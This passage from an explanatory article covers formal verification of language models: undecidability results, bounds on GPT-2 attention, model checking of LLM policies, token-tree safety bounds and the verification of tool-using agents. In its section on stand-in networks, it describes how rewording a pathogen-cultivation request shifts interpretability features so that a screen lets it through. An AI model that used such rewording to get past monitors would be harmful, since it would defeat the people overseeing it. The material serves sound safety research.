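By repeating this, a transformer can evaluate any polynomial in the symbol counts. The end marker occurs exactly once, so it can supply the constants. One such transformer accepts a string with x a's and y b's if x² − 2y² = 1, so it accepts "aaabb" because 9 − 8 = 1. Deciding whether a transformer of this kind accepts any string therefore means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no algorithm can decide it for every equation. Two layers are enough because any such equation can be rewritten as a set of quadratic ones. The case of a single softmax layer is open,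 according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026).

The argument still works with finite precision if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, so that doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits. But the precision can't have a fixed upper limit, because longer texts produce finer fractions.

Transformers can also learn to compare counts in this way, at least approximately. Sälzer and colleagues trained small softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's is at most the kth power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The models were right on about 99% of strings with up to 500 symbols and at least 94% of strings with 501 to 1,000.

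A language model can also write intermediate steps before it answers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that idealised softmax transformers can carry out any computation in this way, so no algorithm can answer every question about what they will eventually write.

### State space models

Some language models use a state space model instead of attention. It keeps one vector h of fixed size and updates it after each token x:

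hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

Here A is a matrix and b a vector, and both can depend on the token. Alsmann and Lange prove that the emptiness problem is undecidable for these models too. Their proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers with two counters they can raise, lower or test for zero. The input string lists the steps of a supposed run. The state vector tracks the counters by adding 1 or −1 at each step, and the rest of the network checks that every step is legal. The model accepts some string exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. As with transformers, the proof still works when precision grows logarithmically with input length.

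### Fixing the precision or the length

With fixed precision, every parameter and intermediate result comes from a finite set of numbers, and the computer rounds after each operation. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) describes this assumption as part of what connects transformers to finite automata and temporal logic. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, so a proof applies only to the order of summation it assumes.

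Fixed precision gives a state space model the finite set of states that model checking needs. If the model accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than the number of possible state vectors, because on a longer string the model must return to an earlier vector, and the tokens in between can be cut out. A search needs only polynomial memory, because it can extend a string one token at a time and store only the current vector and the number of steps. But a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸, far too many to list.

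| Model | Precision | Text length | Does it accept any string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer, two attention layers | grows with length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | fixed | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| State space model | grows with length | unlimited | undecidable |
| State space model, diagonal A | fixed | unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
| State space model | unlimited | limited, in unary | NP-complete |

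PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. Limiting the string length makes the problem easier because an accepted string is then short enough to serve as a certificate. If the limit is written in binary, the problem for diagonal models is PSPACE-hard and lies in NEXP. For transformers with two attention layers, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that proving that there is no leak is coNP-complete when both length and precision are limited. The earlier *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, showed that fixed-width arithmetic makes emptiness decidable for transformers, though still NEXP-hard in some cases.

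Deployed language models have fixed precision and usually a maximum text length, so the undecidability theorems do not strictly apply to them. The theorems rule out a general method that works for all lengths, and the other results suggest that fixing the precision and length won't by itself make verification practical.

### Why bounds through attention become loose

The alternative is to bound a transformer's behaviour over a small region of inputs, as the image verifiers did. Even the tiny vision transformers in the competition were hard to bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) cites the dot products in attention as one of the computations that make transformers extremely difficult to verify.

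In a ReLU layer, a verifier multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, but to compute an attention score it must multiply a query by a key, and both are uncertain. Suppose the query is 2 + x and the key is 2 − x, where the input x lies between −1 and 1. Their product is 4 − x², which always lies between 3 and 4. A verifier that stores only ranges records each factor as between 1 and 3, so it bounds the product between 1 and 9.

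Softmax then magnifies the error. Suppose a second token's score is always 1 lower than the first's. If these are the only two tokens, the first one's weight is always 0.73. But if the verifier tracks only that the first score lies between 1 and 9 and the second between 0 and 8, it can only bound that weight between 0.001 and 0.9999.

Bounding each attention weight separately also leaves out the fact that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two to both be 0.5. But the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second, so the first token always gets the most attention.

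The layer multiplies these uncertain weights by uncertain values, and the result goes into the next layer's queries and keys, where the errors multiply again. Transformers also rescale each vector by dividing it by its spread. If the lower bound on the spread is close to zero, the bounds on the result become very wide. In BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, plain intervals became about 10¹⁵ wide at this step.

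### The first layers of GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied a more precise method to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The version they used has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute their own scores. It represents each token with 768 numbers.

The region allowed all 6,144 numbers representing an eight-token text to change by up to 0.001 at once. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest text with a different token, so the region contains no text except the original. The property required that, for a given head and position, the same token receive the most attention throughout the region.

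To keep the link between queries and keys, the researchers used zonotopes that also allow products of the shared variables. Storing each score in full would take 768², or about 590,000, of these terms, called generators, so the researchers instead computed the bounds directly from the formula for the score. This took between one and five seconds per text.

For the second layer, they approximated all the earlier computation with a linear function around the original text. They kept the 128 most important of the 6,144 directions and put the rest into an error term.

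| Model and attention layer | Permitted change | Certified | Attack failed | Intervals | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2, first | 0.005 | 9.6% | 24.6% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

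If the certificates are sound, the true figure lies between the "certified" and "attack failed" columns. The gap is 2.5 percentage points in the first layer, 30 in the second and 35 in the third, though the last figure comes from a single text. CROWN does worse than plain intervals here because each score is a sum of 64 products and CROWN bounds each product separately, so errors add up where the real terms would partly cancel. For the second layer of GPT-2, the paper reports about 22 seconds per text in one place and about 220 in another. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, took 45 minutes.

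Beyond the first layer, these certificates aren't strict proofs. The researchers estimated part of the error term from 30 sampled points and multiplied it by a safety factor. A bound that needs no sampling exists, but on a small test model it was 75 to about 2,000 times larger. In a separate check of GPT-2's output, a safety factor of 1.5 led to two certificates that an attack broke, so the researchers raised the factor to 2.

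Some other figures in the paper are also hard to reconcile with soundness. In GPT-2's first layer, the method certified in 95.4% of cases that a head keeps at least 20% of its attention on a chosen token, but the attack failed in only 89.0%. A sound method cannot certify a case where an attack succeeds, so either some certificates or the comparison must be wrong.

The output check covers all 12 layers and tests whether GPT-2 still predicts the same next token from a vocabulary of 50,257. The method certified 92% of 50 texts for changes of up to 0.001 and 40% for changes of up to 0.002, taking about 22 seconds per text. The attack failed on 96% of the texts at 0.001 and 90% at 0.002. Most of the loss in certification at 0.002 comes from the rough bound used for all but the 20 most likely tokens.

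### Verifying the stand-ins for GPT-2's layers

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use regions that are closer to real changes in wording. They study the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model and represent its computation as a short list of labelled features. In one example, such a network's strongest features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen concern pathogens. After a small rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so someone screening requests by these features would let the reworded sentence through.

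The researchers used CORA, the verifier that also took part in the image and control competitions, to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the part of the model it imitates. Each bound applies to a region of inputs, which the researchers drew around the vectors that reached each layer when they ran reworded sentences through the model. Ideally, the region would start from all the synonyms of every word and pass through the earlier layers, but the bounds then become too loose. As with the chatbot filter's boxes, another rewording could still fall outside the region they drew.

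At layer 1 of GPT-2, one type of stand-in always stays within 1 of the model's value in each of the 768 coordinates. Rewording a sentence can change the model's vectors by about as much. The bounds grow in later layers, but loose verification is not the only cause, because the differences that attacks find grow too. For a stand-in at layer 6, retraining that took the verifier's bounds into account reduced the largest possible difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed.

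The researchers also checked stand-ins for four other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, they would have to prove that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they used is about five times too small for this. They suggest using more computing time, enlarging the regions or retraining the model.

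Proving some properties may require retraining the model, because better bounds cannot prove a property that the model does not have. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed 21% of the time.

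## Language models checked in grid worlds and token by token

A language model can be model-checked without bounding its internal calculations if its task is small. A program prompts the model for its action in each state, then checks all the answers together as one system. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this with five small open models and three simple tasks in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*.

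### From replies to a Markov chain

One of the tasks is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with squares numbered from 0 to 15. The agent starts on square 0 and must reach square 15 without falling into one of four holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. A formal task model lists every state and action, along with these probabilities.

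The check works as follows:

1. Insert the current state into a fixed prompt that describes the task and asks for the next action.
2. Send the prompt to the language model and convert its reply into an action, or use a default action if the reply contains no valid one.
3. Look up where that action can lead, and add any new states to the list.
4. Repeat until every state on the list has an answer.

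On square 0, for example, the reply "right" can lead to square 1, to square 4, or back to square 0 if the agent slides against the edge. The program then queries the model about squares 1 and 4. It never queries the model about squares that the model's choices cannot reach.

This produces an induced Markov chain, the graph of states and transition probabilities left once a policy has fixed every choice of action. The researchers passed it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. To find the chance of a fall, a checker can set up one equation per state. Suppose the model answers "right" on square 14, next to the goal. The agent then reaches the goal, slides up to square 10 or stays where it is, each with probability 1/3. If h is the chance of eventually falling in, then

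h(14) = (0 + h(10) + h(14)) / 3

and so h(14) is half of h(10). Solving all the equations together gives the chance of a fall from the starting square, over every possible run.

### Three tasks and five models

Gross and colleagues compared the language models, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with small networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In the stock task, a trader buys, sells or holds stock as prices change and should avoid bankruptcy.

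| Policy | Frozen Lake: chance of falling | States, time | Stocks: chance of bankruptcy | States, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17, over 4 hours | – | timed out at 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17, 13 s | 0.15 | 691, 678 s |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17, 3 s | 0 | 48, 10 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17, 14 s | 0 | 94, 133 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4, 0.5 s | 0 | 48, 8 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14, under 1 s | 0 | 130, under 1 s |

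Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because the property only requires the agent to avoid the holes, not to reach the goal. The agent reached only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start. The only way to stay within four squares and never risk a hole is to answer "up" everywhere in the top row, so the agent slides back and forth there forever. The zeros in the stock task may have a similar explanation, since a trader who never buys cannot go bankrupt.

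The reinforcement-learning policy, by contrast, did about as well as possible. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used Storm to calculate that the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822.

In the third task, a taxi had to reach a gas station before running out of fuel. Three of the five language models were certain to run out, while the reinforcement-learning policy never did. DeepSeek-R1 also never ran out, but in two of its six states it gave no valid action and the program used the default, so its result reflects both the model's choices and the default action.

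Nearly all the checking time was spent waiting for the language models' replies. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it averaged 15 minutes per state in the lake task. At that rate, even the 48 states that Mistral reached in the stock task would have taken 12 hours, and the full stock model of 14,551 states would take five months. The checks on the BDI rescue robot and satellite covered far more states than most of the language-model checks, because each new state required only running a program.

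### What the check depends on

Gross and colleagues needed a finite model of the task, one fixed prompt for each state, an agent without memory, and repeatable replies, which they obtained by fixing the random seed.

Nobody has a complete list of the states and probabilities for a website or a customer, so researchers can instead learn a Markov model from an agent's recorded behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that do this, but none of the studies it reviewed applied this kind of probabilistic model checking to the plans of language-model agents. A learned model may omit events that never appeared in the records, and any proof about the model would not cover those events.

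The result holds only for the exact wording of the prompt. If someone rephrases it, the model may choose different actions, and the researchers have to query every state again. The prompt also determines which states the model can tell apart. The taxi prompt gave the position and the fuel level but did not mention the passenger, so the model had to treat a taxi with a passenger and one without alike.

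An agent without memory gives the same answer each time it returns to a square, so a few queries cover runs of any length. If the prompt also listed the agent's earlier moves, as it normally does for assistants that use tools, every history would need its own query. Each step on the ice has up to three outcomes, so 20 steps allow up to 3²⁰ histories, or about 3.5 billion, even though the task has only 17 states.

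A model that replies randomly can still be checked in principle. If it answers "up" with probability 0.7 and "left" with probability 0.3, the Markov chain can include both branches. But the checker needs those probabilities, and the software that ran the models did not provide them. They are also harder to calculate for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of "up" is then the sum of the probabilities of every line of reasoning that ends in "up".

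Fixing the seed may not make replies repeatable. Even when a model always picks the most likely token, its reply on a shared server can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to batching, in which a server processes several requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Tiny differences like this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be different.

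*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 requests that ask a model to call a function. Two of them led to a different call when the shape of the batch changed. The paper's remedy gives a protected request the same position and amount of space in every batch, which kept the request's output identical in the tests. Without a remedy like this, a deployed agent could take an action that is not in the chain Storm checked.

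### Letting the language model write the policy

The poor results of 2025 are partly due to the small models used. In the 2026 study, Gross used two much stronger language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, and changed the method. The language model reads the task model and the property, then writes all the weights of a small ReLU network. Storm then checks that network as the policy.

A language model can do this because ReLU units can express logical rules exactly, as in the NP-completeness proof. For a taxi whose fuel level is a whole number, the rule "fuel is at least 4" becomes

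ReLU(fuel − 3) − ReLU(fuel − 4)

With 6 units of fuel this gives 3 − 2 = 1, and with 2 units it gives 0.

All 18 runs produced a policy with the highest possible probability of success, which was 0.822 on Frozen Lake. Frozen Lake is a well-known benchmark, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training. The largest task had 16,496 states.

The model checker Storm found errors that ordinary tests would probably have missed. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1 although it chose the best action in only 37.9% of states, because the taxi never entered the remaining states. The language model then revised the weights and raised the share to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. Given Storm's result, the language model repaired the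 network. Gross also took six networks written for two jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four always finished the third job, and the other two never did.

This approach avoids the trouble with wording and random replies because the finished network takes numbers as input and no longer changes. It still requires a finite task model and an agent without memory. The proof covers only the network, so it does not guarantee what the language model would do if it made the decisions itself.

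### Generation as a tree of tokens

A checker can also treat the token-by-token generation of a reply as the system to check. Each state is the text so far, and each transition adds one token with the probability the model assigns it. This requires no task model and no fixed seed, because the checker reads the probabilities directly. But the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this generally makes it impossible to calculate the exact probability of a harmful reply.

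*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMCHECKER, a tool that keeps only the most likely tokens. At each step, it adds tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a "rest" state, where the analysis stops. Storm then calculates the probability that the text develops a given property, such as a strong similarity to a copyrighted passage.

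The tree still grows quickly, because two different texts never merge into one state. In one test, the researchers gave Mistral-7B the words "The player won because" and examined the next five tokens, with k = 15 and α = 0.8. The tree had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. With k = 5 and 20 tokens, a full tree has 5²⁰ leaves, or about 95 trillion. Building and checking that tree at the speed of the Mistral test would take roughly 700,000 years.

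Cutting tokens also weakens the guarantee, and the effect compounds at every step:

| Probability kept at each step | Kept after 20 tokens | Not examined |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Suppose replies are 20 tokens long, the kept tokens carry 99% of the probability at each step, and the checker finds bad replies with a total probability of 0.001. The true probability of a bad reply is then at least 0.001, but it could be as high as 0.183 if every reply in the rest states is bad. To leave out no more than 1% of the total probability, the checker would have to keep about 99.95% at each step.

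LLMCHECKER's probabilities are therefore exact for the truncated tree but only lower bounds for the model. In the Mistral test, it gave a probability of 0.0365 that the text would lean towards male terms. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps guarantees only that the tree contains at least 33% of the total, so the true figure could be as high as 0.71. It could be even higher if the 15 most likely tokens sometimes held less than 80%. Because the tree omits some texts, a result of zero does not prove that the model never produces a text of the kind being checked.

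Wording matters here too. When the researchers replaced "player" with "athlete" or "champ", male-leaning text became much more likely than with "contestant" or "jock".

### Harmful replies behind a refusal

A lower bound can still help find hidden problems. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) builds on LLMCHECKER to measure how likely a model is to give a harmful reply that an ordinary test would miss. Its tree also sends discarded probability to an "unknown" state. A second language model judges whether the text at each leaf is harmful, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful leaves. The program processes all texts of the same length together, which uses graphics processors more efficiently but does not shrink the tree.

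The researchers tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every request when they always picked the most likely token, yet the computed probability of a harmful reply ranged from 0.002 to 0.211 across the models. To test whether these probabilities predict actual behavior, the researchers drew 100 replies to each of 540 prompts per model. Prompts with a higher computed probability tended to produce harmful replies more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

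A low score is weak evidence of safety, though. In part of the study, the tree kept at most two tokens at each of eight steps, so it had no more than 256 leaves. It would contain at least 92% of the total probability if the two tokens always covered 99% at each step, but could contain less if they covered less. The scores also depend on what the second model judges harmful.

### Bounds from both sides

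To prove that a reply is probably safe, a verifier also has to account for the probability of replies it has not examined. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a form of branch and bound. It always extends the most likely unfinished text and keeps two bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply. The lower bound is the total probability of finished replies that passed the test, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for those that failed.

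For example, suppose the verifier has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.65 and unacceptable ones with 0.15. The remaining 0.2 belongs to unfinished texts, so the probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0.65 and 0.85. If the developer requires at least 0.9, the verifier can already reject the prompt. The bounds are valid whenever the verifier stops. No other verifier that builds the tree one text at a time can resolve every text above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

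Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts designed to provoke bad replies. They limited replies to 16 tokens when checking for leaks of private data and 32 tokens when checking for insecure code or toxic text. Checking a prompt for insecure code or toxic text took about two minutes. With a required probability of 0.9, the verifier left 46% of the code cases and 21% of the toxicity cases undecided. A verifier that drew random replies left far more undecided, because it often drew the same replies again.

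Models that reason before answering are harder to cover because their reasoning is usually much longer than 32 tokens. The researchers therefore sampled lines of reasoning and checked only the answers that could follow each one. They did this for two reasoning models. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test, 22% for one model and 49% for the other still had a proven chance of more than 10% that the final answer would be insecure.

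Computing these bounds requires access to the model's token probabilities, and each bound applies to a single prompt. A reply that reaches the length limit counts as finished, so the proof doesn't cover anything the model would have written after that point. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search space explodes again with longer replies.

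## A tool-using assistant over many steps

In the grid-world checks, every task had a short, complete list of states, and the language model answered without memory. An assistant that books dinners and flights has no such list, and it needs to remember what it has done. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) tests such assistants on simulated food deliveries, visits to shops and restaurants, and travel bookings. It gives the agent 66 tools: 33 look something up, 27 change something, such as an order, and six are general. Of its 400 tasks, 100 combine several of these areas.

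### Counting the runs

A trajectory is one complete run of an agent, including every observation, output, tool call and result. If the agent can pick any of 66 tools at each call, two calls allow 66² = 4,356 sequences of tools, and 30 calls allow 66³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁵⁴. If each call also had ten possible arguments, such as ten restaurants, 30 calls would allow about 4 × 10⁸⁴ sequences.

Most of these sequences make no sense, because the tools have 512 dependencies between them. For example, the agent must look up an order's details before changing the order. Even if these dependencies left only ten usable tools at each step, there would be 10³⁰ sequences. At 144 million a second, the speed of the graphics-processor tool, listing them would take about 220 trillion years.

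Thirty calls is also a modest number. On *VitaBench*, models that reason before answering averaged 61 turns per task, and other models averaged 70. *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses the same benchmark and allows up to 300 steps per run. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the successor to *VitaBench*, tests agents on long-term interactions with users.

Runs can branch for five reasons:

| Source of branching | Example | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
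|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | the assistant asks "Which evening?" or "What date suits you?" | yes, if the hardware is repeatable |
| Tool arguments | it requests a table for 7:00 or for 7:30 | yes, because the model writes arguments as tokens |
| Tool results | a search finds three restaurants or none | no |
| User's replies | "Friday", "whenever" or a new request | no |
| Changes in the outside world | someone else takes the last table | no |

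The benchmark is simpler than real life in that its tools are ordinary Python functions, which always give the same result for the same call on the same database. The user is another language model, which reveals its requirements gradually and can word them differently each time.

The runs still diverged when the researchers set the temperature to 0, so that each model should always pick the most likely token. They gave each model every task four times. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, succeeded in 30% of its attempts at the 100 combined tasks. It succeeded at least once on 61 tasks but all four times on only six, so on 55 tasks the same request sometimes led to success and sometimes to failure. The researchers attribute this to small disturbances that add up over many turns, although the simulated user and the language model that graded the runs may also have contributed.

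A developer can try to make the agent deterministic, but has no control over users, tools or the outside world, so a proof has to cover everything they might do. Even with a deterministic agent, a user who has three possible replies at each of ten points can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different runs. Real users can type anything, so the lack of a formal domain for text is a problem here too.

### Why the graph becomes a tree

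BDI programs also have enormous numbers of runs, but many of them reach the same states. Suppose an assistant has three independent errands: book a table, order flowers and reserve a taxi. A BDI program can record its progress as three yes/no beliefs, which gives eight states, and the order in which it completes a given set of errands doesn't affect which state it reaches.

A language-model agent's state includes its transcript, and "table, then flowers" is a different transcript from "flowers, then table". There is one empty history, three with one errand, six with two and six with all three, which makes 16. The gap widens quickly:

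| Errands | States of the BDI program | Histories of the language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

These figures hold only if each errand always adds the same text to the transcript. In practice the wording varies, so there are far more histories.

Repeated attempts increase the difference. If the taxi company does not answer, the BDI program can try again from the same state as before. The model checker adds an edge back to that state, so its finite graph covers any number of attempts. The language-model agent's transcript gains an entry with every attempt, so the agent never returns to an earlier state and its runs form a tree whose branches never merge.

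A checker can safely merge two histories into one state only if the agent would behave the same way after both. A BDI program guarantees this when both histories leave it with the same beliefs, goals and intentions, because its code chooses actions only from those. In *VitaBench*'s formal description, the agent's next action depends on the whole history of actions and observations. For example, an assistant that has called the taxi company three times may give up and suggest the bus. The checker would have to prove that the difference between the histories doesn't affect the model's behavior, and bounds on transformers quickly become too loose for that.

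Partial-order reduction fails for the same reason, because two orders of events are redundant only if they lead to the same state.

### Context limits, summaries and seeds

The limit on text length makes the tree of transcripts finite, but still far too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of full length. If the program drops the oldest text when it reaches the limit, two histories can merge once the part where they differ is gone. This requires all the later text to match word for word, and the early difference has usually affected that text.

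Many agents replace old text with a summary. If the model writes the summary freely, different histories usually produce different summaries, so few histories merge into the same state. A fixed form works better. If the program keeps only three yes/no fields (table booked, taxi booked, payment confirmed) and the remaining budget in ten bands, there are 2³ × 10 = 80 possible forms. If the model sees only the form and one user request from a fixed list, a checker can query it about every combination, as in the grid worlds.

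However, the assistant loses any information the form leaves out. If a user mentions a nut allergy at the start, the form needs a field for allergies to retain it. The model may also fill in the form incorrectly, and a check that begins with the completed form would not detect the error.

At best, fixing the seed makes the agent a deterministic rule that maps each history to an action. Fixing the seed does not merge any histories, and the tree still branches at every user reply and tool result.

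### Plans translated into finite models

Researchers have avoided this tree by verifying something smaller than the agent. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) checked plans written in ordinary language. GPT-5 translated each plan into the input language of NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker. Most facts became yes/no variables, and each action became a rule with conditions and effects. A stage counter kept the actions in order, and the property to check was that the plan eventually reaches the goal. The model is easy to check because the plan is one sequence of actions with no branches.

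About 7% of the translations were unusable. On the rest, the verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, without a model checker, it scored 99.65% and took a third of the time. Most of the extra errors probably came from the translation, since the model checker's logic is unlikely to be the problem. Some translated models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

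The proof therefore covers the translated plan, assuming that the translation is faithful and that each action has exactly its listed effects. It no longer applies if the restaurant is full and the agent changes its plan.

Correct syntax is weak evidence that a translation is faithful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a test in which an older model, GPT-4o, wrote planning problems in a formal language. About 96% had correct syntax, but only 25% had the right meaning.

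### Workflows with a language model inside

A finite model can also cover unplanned runs if it allows the language model to do anything. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentVerify, a system that treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine. Suppose the program around an assistant blocks payments unless a yes/no variable records that the user has confirmed. The checker can ignore the transcript and let the model choose any tool at any time. This over-approximates the assistant's behavior, so a proof that the assistant never pays without confirmation holds for every possible transcript.

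The same approach cannot prove that the assistant books the restaurant the user wanted, because the assistant chooses the wrong one in some runs of the finite model, and nothing in the surrounding program rules those runs out.

Another tool in the survey, AgentProof, extracts the graph of steps from an agent's workflow and checks it before the agent runs. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. AgentProof can check a graph of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. However, it works only when the whole workflow is fixed in advance, and most deployed agents decide their steps as they go.

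*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the content of the steps. A language model annotates each step with preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. The proof assistant Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. Before one software-repair workflow ran, Lean4Agent detected that the step meant to verify the repair would lack the evidence it needed, because every step was set to run without the conversation history.

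These proofs assume that the language model can produce a result that satisfies a step's postconditions whenever the step's preconditions hold, an assumption called *LLMExec*. They show that the steps fit together if each one meets its postconditions, but not how often that happens. If each of 30 steps succeeded with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole workflow would succeed about 74% of the time.

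In tests with five language models, workflows that passed the check completed 58% of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 43% for workflows that failed it. The comparison used only three workflows of each kind. In one failed run, the agent treated a repair as verified although some tests were still failing, so the step's postcondition was false. The researchers found 36 errors in 1,460 annotations, and correcting them did not change any verdict.

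### Checking a run after it has finished

A finished run has no branches left, so a checker only needs to establish what happened. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break the user's request into simple conditions and extract the relevant facts from the run's record. Dafny, a language for verified programs, and the solver Z3 then combine those facts.

In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300, which is within budget, but the flight arrives on March 16 and the hotel booking begins on March 15. The solver rejects the run because the hotel booking doesn't begin on the day of arrival. A language model that evaluated the whole run at once might miss the one-day difference.

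On *VitaBench* runs from seven agents, this method agreed with the reference verdicts in 64–82% of cases, depending on the agent. The same language model agreed in 59–74% of cases when it judged alone. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three leading language models, not from people.

The proof assumes that the language model chose the right conditions and extracted the right facts. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these two tasks. Once the facts are known, the solver only has to confirm statements such as 750 ≤ 800. Even a correct verdict comes too late to prevent a bad booking, and it covers only one run, so it guarantees nothing about the next.

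### Markov models learned from recorded runs

To analyze an agent's future runs, a checker needs a model of how the agent behaves. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds this model from observation and applies the method to an agent that uses 14 tools to repair software. Developers define a few states by hand, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". As the agent works, a program counts how often each action leads from one state to another. Storm, the probabilistic model checker used for the grid worlds, can then calculate probabilities such as the chance that the agent never attempts a repair.

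This approach restores merging by defining every history in which the agent is collecting information as the same state, whatever happened before. The calculation assumes that the future depends only on the current state, which may be false.

Suppose an assistant tries to make a payment in 100 recorded runs. It succeeds on the first attempt in 50. In the other 50 it tries once more, succeeding in 5 and handing 45 over to a person. A learned model with a single "paying" state combines all 150 attempts: 55 succeeded, 50 led to another attempt and 45 ended in a handover. The model gives the correct overall success rate of 55%. But it also gives every attempt a 1/3 chance of leading to another, so it predicts a third attempt in one run in nine, although the assistant never made one.

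Unobserved paths are a more serious problem, and Koohestani acknowledges that the method proves nothing about them. If the assistant never charged a card twice in the recorded runs, a model based on simple counts gives a double charge a probability of zero.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) infers the states instead of defining them by hand. A language model sorts actions and results into categories, and a program arranges the recorded runs in a tree. An algorithm called Alergia then merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations are similar. This can preserve relevant history, such as an earlier failed payment, if that history visibly changes what the agent does next. But it needs enough data. The researchers learned each model from 20 runs, which have a 36% chance of missing a branch that the agent takes 5% of the time.

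Developers can test a learned model on runs they did not use to build it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this for seven controlled agent systems, using half the runs to fit each model and half to test it. The predicted and observed reliability curves never differed by more than about five percentage points. A good fit supports the model for similar runs, but does not show whether it still holds when users or tools behave differently.

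### No exhaustive check of a long task so far

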